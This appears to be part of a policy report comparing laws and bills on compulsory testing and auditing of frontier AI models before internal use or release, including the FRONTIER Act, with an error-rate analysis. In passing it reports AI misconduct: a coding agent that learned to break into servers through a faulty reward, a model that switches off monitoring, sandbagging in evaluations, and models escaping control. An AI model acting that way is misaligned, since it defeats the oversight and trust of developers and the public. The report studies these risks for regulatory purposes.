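| Time of the check | What it can still prevent | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| During training | A faulty reward that would teach later checkpoints to break rules | Abilities that appear later, and customer safeguards that do not exist yet |
| Before internal use | Break-ins or sabotage by the model while staff use it | Flaws that appear only in long or unusual tasks |
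| Before release | Misuse by customers, and publication of dangerous weights | Harm that has already happened inside the company |
| After release | Further harm from a fault that someone has found | The first incident |

For example, an auditor who saw the coding agent's reward formula during training could get the developer to change it before the agent learned to break into servers.

The British AI Security Institute suggests testing when something important changes instead of on a single date. Testers would examine a model if it beat the previous best results on general benchmarks, even during training. They would test again after a significant update, such as adding web search, and when outside research gave users new ways to improve the model's performance.

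Requiring outside approval before any internal use would be impractical. A developer saves many checkpoints, and its staff have to run some of them to find out what the models can do. A law could let a small team test each checkpoint on isolated computers, and require an outside check before the model gets access to the internet or the company's main code. The auditor would have to check the isolation too, since OpenAI wrongly believed that its test environment was isolated.

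A check before release is still the most useful defence against misuse. Release opens the model to millions of customers whom the developer can't vet as it can its employees, and some of them may want help with a pathogen. The filters for customers may not be ready to test until shortly before release. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the check is the last chance to stop a dangerous model from spreading, because published weights can't be recalled. And a company that wants to start selling has a strong reason to hand over whatever evidence the check requires.

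Legislators can easily overlook internal use. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems that companies offer to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack began in a structured test of an unreleased model, so the bill would apparently not have covered it.

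### Laws and bills compared

Illinois has passed an audit requirement, unlike California and New York. The duties under its law, SB 315, begin in 2027, and from 2028 large developers must have an independent auditor check every year whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A bad report does not by itself stop a release.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. If an evaluation raises serious concerns about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce that risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. But developers do not need official approval before offering a model to European customers, and the Act's recitals exempt some models that companies use only internally.

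In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that comes closer to making release depend on testing. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of advanced models to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers that deployed a model without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no minimum score, so a developer could take part, get a bad result and still release the model.

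The Trump administration has relied on voluntary measures. Developers can offer their models to CAISI, the government's testing centre, for evaluation before release. An executive order of June 2026 moved slightly towards a larger role for government. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence provides for independent assessments but has no legal force. Sexton objects that developers can withdraw from a voluntary review at any time.

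Anthropic has privately sent members of Congress a draft AI safety bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and regularly review the largest developers and their models. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. Even then, the department would have to persuade a federal judge to halt the model.

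The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026. The table compares it with the other laws and proposals.

| Law or proposal | Who checks | When | What counts as failing | Who can stop the model | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Independent auditor | Yearly from 2028 | Not following the developer's own framework | Nobody, on the basis of the audit alone | Not needed |
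| EU AI Act (law) | AI Office or experts it appoints | Any time once the model is on the market | Breaking the Act's rules or posing a serious systemic risk | European Commission | EU courts |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Independent auditor, plus a licensed organisation for the largest developers | Yearly, plus at least every six months for the largest | Not following the framework, or risks that outweigh benefits | Secretary of Commerce, if a catastrophic risk is imminent | Hearing at the department, then a federal court |
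| Hawley–Blumenthal (bill) | Department of Energy | Before deployment | Not taking part in the programme | The bill bans deployment by developers that do not take part | Ordinary courts |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators | Regularly | Near-term risk above the stated harm thresholds | Federal judge, at the Department of Commerce's request | Higher courts |
| White House review and Accord (voluntary) | CAISI or outside assessors | When the developer agrees | No binding standard | The developer | Not needed |

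### How the FRONTIER Act would work

Every frontier developer would have to publish transparency reports and report serious incidents. Only the larger ones would need outside checks, which come in two tiers. The lower tier covers developers that, over the past three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. Each would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it follows its safety framework. The auditor's pay could not depend on the result, and neither side could have a financial interest in the other. Because a developer must meet both tests, one with almost no customers would not need an audit, however much it spent.

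The bill would also require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), an auditor licensed by the Department of Commerce. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, including those for internal use. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

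The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, internal use or release in these steps:

1. The Secretary gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time, and then issues a provisional order. It lasts up to 45 days.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
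3. The Secretary may then issue a final order with written reasons. It lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds until the Secretary issued a final one. A developer could therefore lose up to 45 days of sales before it could bring an ordinary legal challenge. A developer that violated an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and people who wilfully violated one could go to prison for up to 10 years.

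In the example of the model that switches off monitoring, an order in June could end the model's internal use as well as stop its release. The order would automatically cover models that the developer later trained in substantial part on that model's outputs, but the Secretary would have to separately name a successor that the developer had already trained that way.

A larger gap, Sexton notes, is that the bill never requires anyone to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether to block it. An IVO might issue a report in March and another in September, and the developer could release a new model in between. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could require an extra assessment, but the release would not have to wait for it.

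Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress begins in January. As introduced, the bill would also bar states from enforcing new audit duties on developers, which could displace the Illinois audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released an outline, but not full text, that would let more protective state laws remain in force.

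In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cite a Politico report that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her changes include audits of efforts to have AI build new models with little human involvement. Democrats will control both houses of Congress, but President Trump can veto their bills. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), considers the scope and timing of any new law uncertain. It also describes a much stricter bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists.

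### The case for a binding check

In 2025 Dario Amodei wanted the law to require disclosure but opposed compulsory interpretability tests. By June 2026 he thought disclosure was no longer enough. He argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that frontier models should have to pass tests and audits, as aircraft do, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that does not meet high safety standards. Qualified outsiders would test for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three.

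Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so a law might have imposed useless duties and missed the real dangers. He thinks Claude Mythos Preview has since made the cybersecurity risks clear, and that biological risks may soon become clear too. His evidence is more about what models can do than about harm they have caused. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents leading laboratories have recently disclosed caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Legislators who want to prevent a first catastrophe cannot wait for one as proof, so they have to rely on uncertain estimates of how likely it is.

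The aircraft comparison supports a stricter rule than one that applies only at release. An American manufacturer needs permission to fly a prototype even if only its own test pilots are aboard. By the same logic, a developer would need some form of clearance before its staff gave a powerful new model access to the internet.

Aviation regulators have a much clearer standard. For large airliners, the Federal Aviation Administration expects a failure that would prevent a safe landing to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate that rate from tests of individual parts and knowledge of how they fail. Nobody can make such an estimate for a language model that may behave differently in tests than in use.

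Supporters also argue that only a binding rule can keep competing developers from skipping review. Suppose two developers would each lose $40 million if both delayed their models for a four-week review. If only one waited, it would lose $400 million as its customers moved to the other. Each might accept the review if it were sure the other would too. Without a binding rule, neither can be sure, so both may skip the review.

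Companies sometimes hold back a model voluntarily, as OpenAI did with its next Astra model. But management can reverse a voluntary decision, and several developers have already weakened their safety commitments. The argument for a binding rule is therefore strong when all the important competitors are subject to the same law, and weaker if one of them is in China and sells nothing in the United States.

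A binding rule that applied only at release could also encourage companies to use new models internally. While waiting for approval, a company could use its new model to speed up its own research, and the gap between its public and private models would grow. Companies would then continue to race internally, where a release check could not slow them.

### Licensing by another name

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long argued that people should be free to innovate unless the government can justify stopping them. He warns that compulsory checks can amount to licensing. This could happen even if a statute never mentions a licence. A company that feared a sudden order from the Secretary of Commerce might ask officials for informal approval and delay its release until they answered.

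How far the objection applies depends on what happens if officials do nothing. Licensing keeps a model off the market until someone approves it, whereas Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act let the developer release it unless the government intervenes. Sexton wants a compulsory review before every frontier release and a ban on releasing any model that fails. He says he does not want to slow AI development, but his proposal is a form of licensing, and its supporters have to defend it as one, as supporters of drug approval do.

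A company with good lawyers may also find it easier to comply with a licensing system than a start-up would. Anthropic wants federal law to follow its own draft, which would apply only to the largest developers. That limit would spare small competitors the cost, but a company that helps write the rules can still shape them around the tests it already performs.

### Political discretion

A government could use the power to stop a release to punish a company. Sexton, who supports compulsory vetting, cites the government's order against Claude Fable 5 as a warning. The order followed a tip to officials who had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations. He considers OpenAI's GPT-5.5 similarly capable, yet the government treated it very differently. He asks whether officials were predisposed against Anthropic because it had fallen out with the Department of War. He does not show that they were,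 but the suspicion is hard to dismiss because the government did not explain the order.

Some people fear a government veto, but Sexton replies that the government already has one. A statute could restrain it by requiring stated criteria, evidence and a deadline. The FRONTIER Act would make an emergency order the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might get round this by citing another reason, such as export policy, although the bill would also cover actions based "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk.

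The bill leaves the Secretary considerable discretion. It defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. Under a literal reading, a present risk is enough, even if the disaster itself is far off. A Secretary who disliked a company could use this against it. Anthropic's draft protects developers better, because a judge has to agree before the government can halt a model. But officials would then need evidence that would hold up in court, and tests of a model's internals may not provide it.

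### Capture and the missing pass mark

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose and pay their auditors and IVOs. Sexton fears this could turn badly designed IVOs into rubber stamps, and the Gujarat trial gives good reason to worry. To reduce this risk, the bill would require IVOs to show that they are independent of the AI industry. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report on that independence every year.

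The bill also gives IVOs a reason to be strict. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. To protect its licence, an IVO might list every conceivable weakness, which could make the important ones harder to notice. However, IVOs would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a disaster, so a careless IVO would risk its licence but pay little compensation.

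A harder problem is that there is no agreed pass mark. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill doesn't set one, while under the FRONTIER Act the test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model would pass if its expected benefits were $11 billion. An IVO that put the chance at 1 in 500 would fail the same model, because the expected loss would be $20 billion, and no current test can distinguish between the two probabilities. The people who received the benefits also might not be the people who suffered the disaster.

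The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls third-party assessment "relatively nascent". Its members have an interest in avoiding strict tests, but even Amodei worries about fixing requirements too early, a problem he says Anthropic has seen with its own voluntary rules. Under a rigid list of requirements, he thinks, companies could easily devote 95 per cent of their compliance effort to duties that matter very little, while the list left out some of the biggest risks.

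A legislature can partly avoid the problem by making release depend on narrow findings. For example, it might prohibit release as long as an outside team can reliably get past the filter and obtain instructions for making a pathogen. Experts could still argue over what "reliably" means, but they would not have to estimate the model's total benefit to society. This approach works less well for loss of control, because auditors do not yet have a dependable test for it.

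### Two kinds of mistake

Any release check will stop some harmless models and pass some dangerous ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of models are dangerous, and that a check catches 80 per cent of them but wrongly stops 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 40 | 95 | 135 | 30% |
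| Passed | 10 | 855 | 865 | 1.2% |
| All models | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |

A critic could object that 70 per cent of the stopped models were harmless, while a supporter could reply that the check cut the share of dangerous models on the market from 5 to 1.2 per cent. Both would be right, so the choice depends on how much harm comes from stopping a harmless model and how much from releasing a dangerous one.

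The check prevents 40 dangerous releases but causes 95 wrongful stops. Ignoring the cost of the check itself and the benefits lost by stopping the dangerous models, it is worthwhile if the average dangerous release does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a wrongful stop (95 divided by 40). If a wrongful stop lasts four weeks and costs $40 million, the average dangerous release has to cause at least $95 million in harm. If the stop lasts a year and costs $520 million, the threshold is about $1.2 billion. A quick and fair appeal therefore makes a release check much easier to justify, because it shortens wrongful stops.

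Most dangerous models might never cause a disaster. If one dangerous release in 100 led to a $1 billion incident, the average harm per dangerous release would be $10 million, and the check would not be worth even a four-week stop. If the incident cost $100 billion, the average would be $1 billion, and the check would be well worth it. People who agree about a test's error rates can therefore disagree about whether to require it if they expect different amounts of harm.

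The balance also depends on how common dangerous models are. If only 0.5 per cent were dangerous, about 96 per cent of stopped models would be harmless, and the check would be worthwhile only if the average dangerous release did more than about 25 times as much harm as a wrongful stop. Making the check stricter can have a similar effect. Suppose 5 per cent of models were dangerous, and a stricter check caught 95 per cent of them but wrongly stopped 30 per cent of the harmless ones. For every 1,000 models, it would catch between seven and eight more dangerous ones and wrongly stop 190 more harmless ones, so the extra strictness would be worthwhile only if a dangerous release did more than about 25 times as much harm as a wrongful stop.

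An appeal can introduce new errors. If a second team with the same error rates independently retested the 135 stopped models, and the regulator released those that passed, the number of harmless models still stopped would fall from 95 to about 10. But eight more dangerous models would reach the public, making 18 in all. If the second team tended to make the same mistakes as the first, the appeal would change far fewer results.

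Harm that happens before the check further weakens the case for a gate at release. If half the harm from dangerous models occurred during internal use, the gate could prevent only the other half. The average dangerous model would then have to do nearly five times as much harm as a wrongful stop, instead of 2.4 times, for the gate to be worthwhile.

All these error rates are invented. The real ones could be much worse than 80 and 10 per cent for hidden flaws, since investigators in the British institute's sandbagging game at first misjudged four of the five models. Checking whether a filter blocks known dangerous requests could be much more accurate.

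A regulator can reduce the harm from both mistakes if it has options between approval and a ban. Sexton suggests releasing models in tiers, starting with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure, and making every decision temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. A hospital's security team could then use a model barred from general release to find weaknesses in its own systems while the auditors tested the model again. Tiered release would not help with a model that might escape its developer's control, because giving access even to trusted users would give the model more chances to escape.
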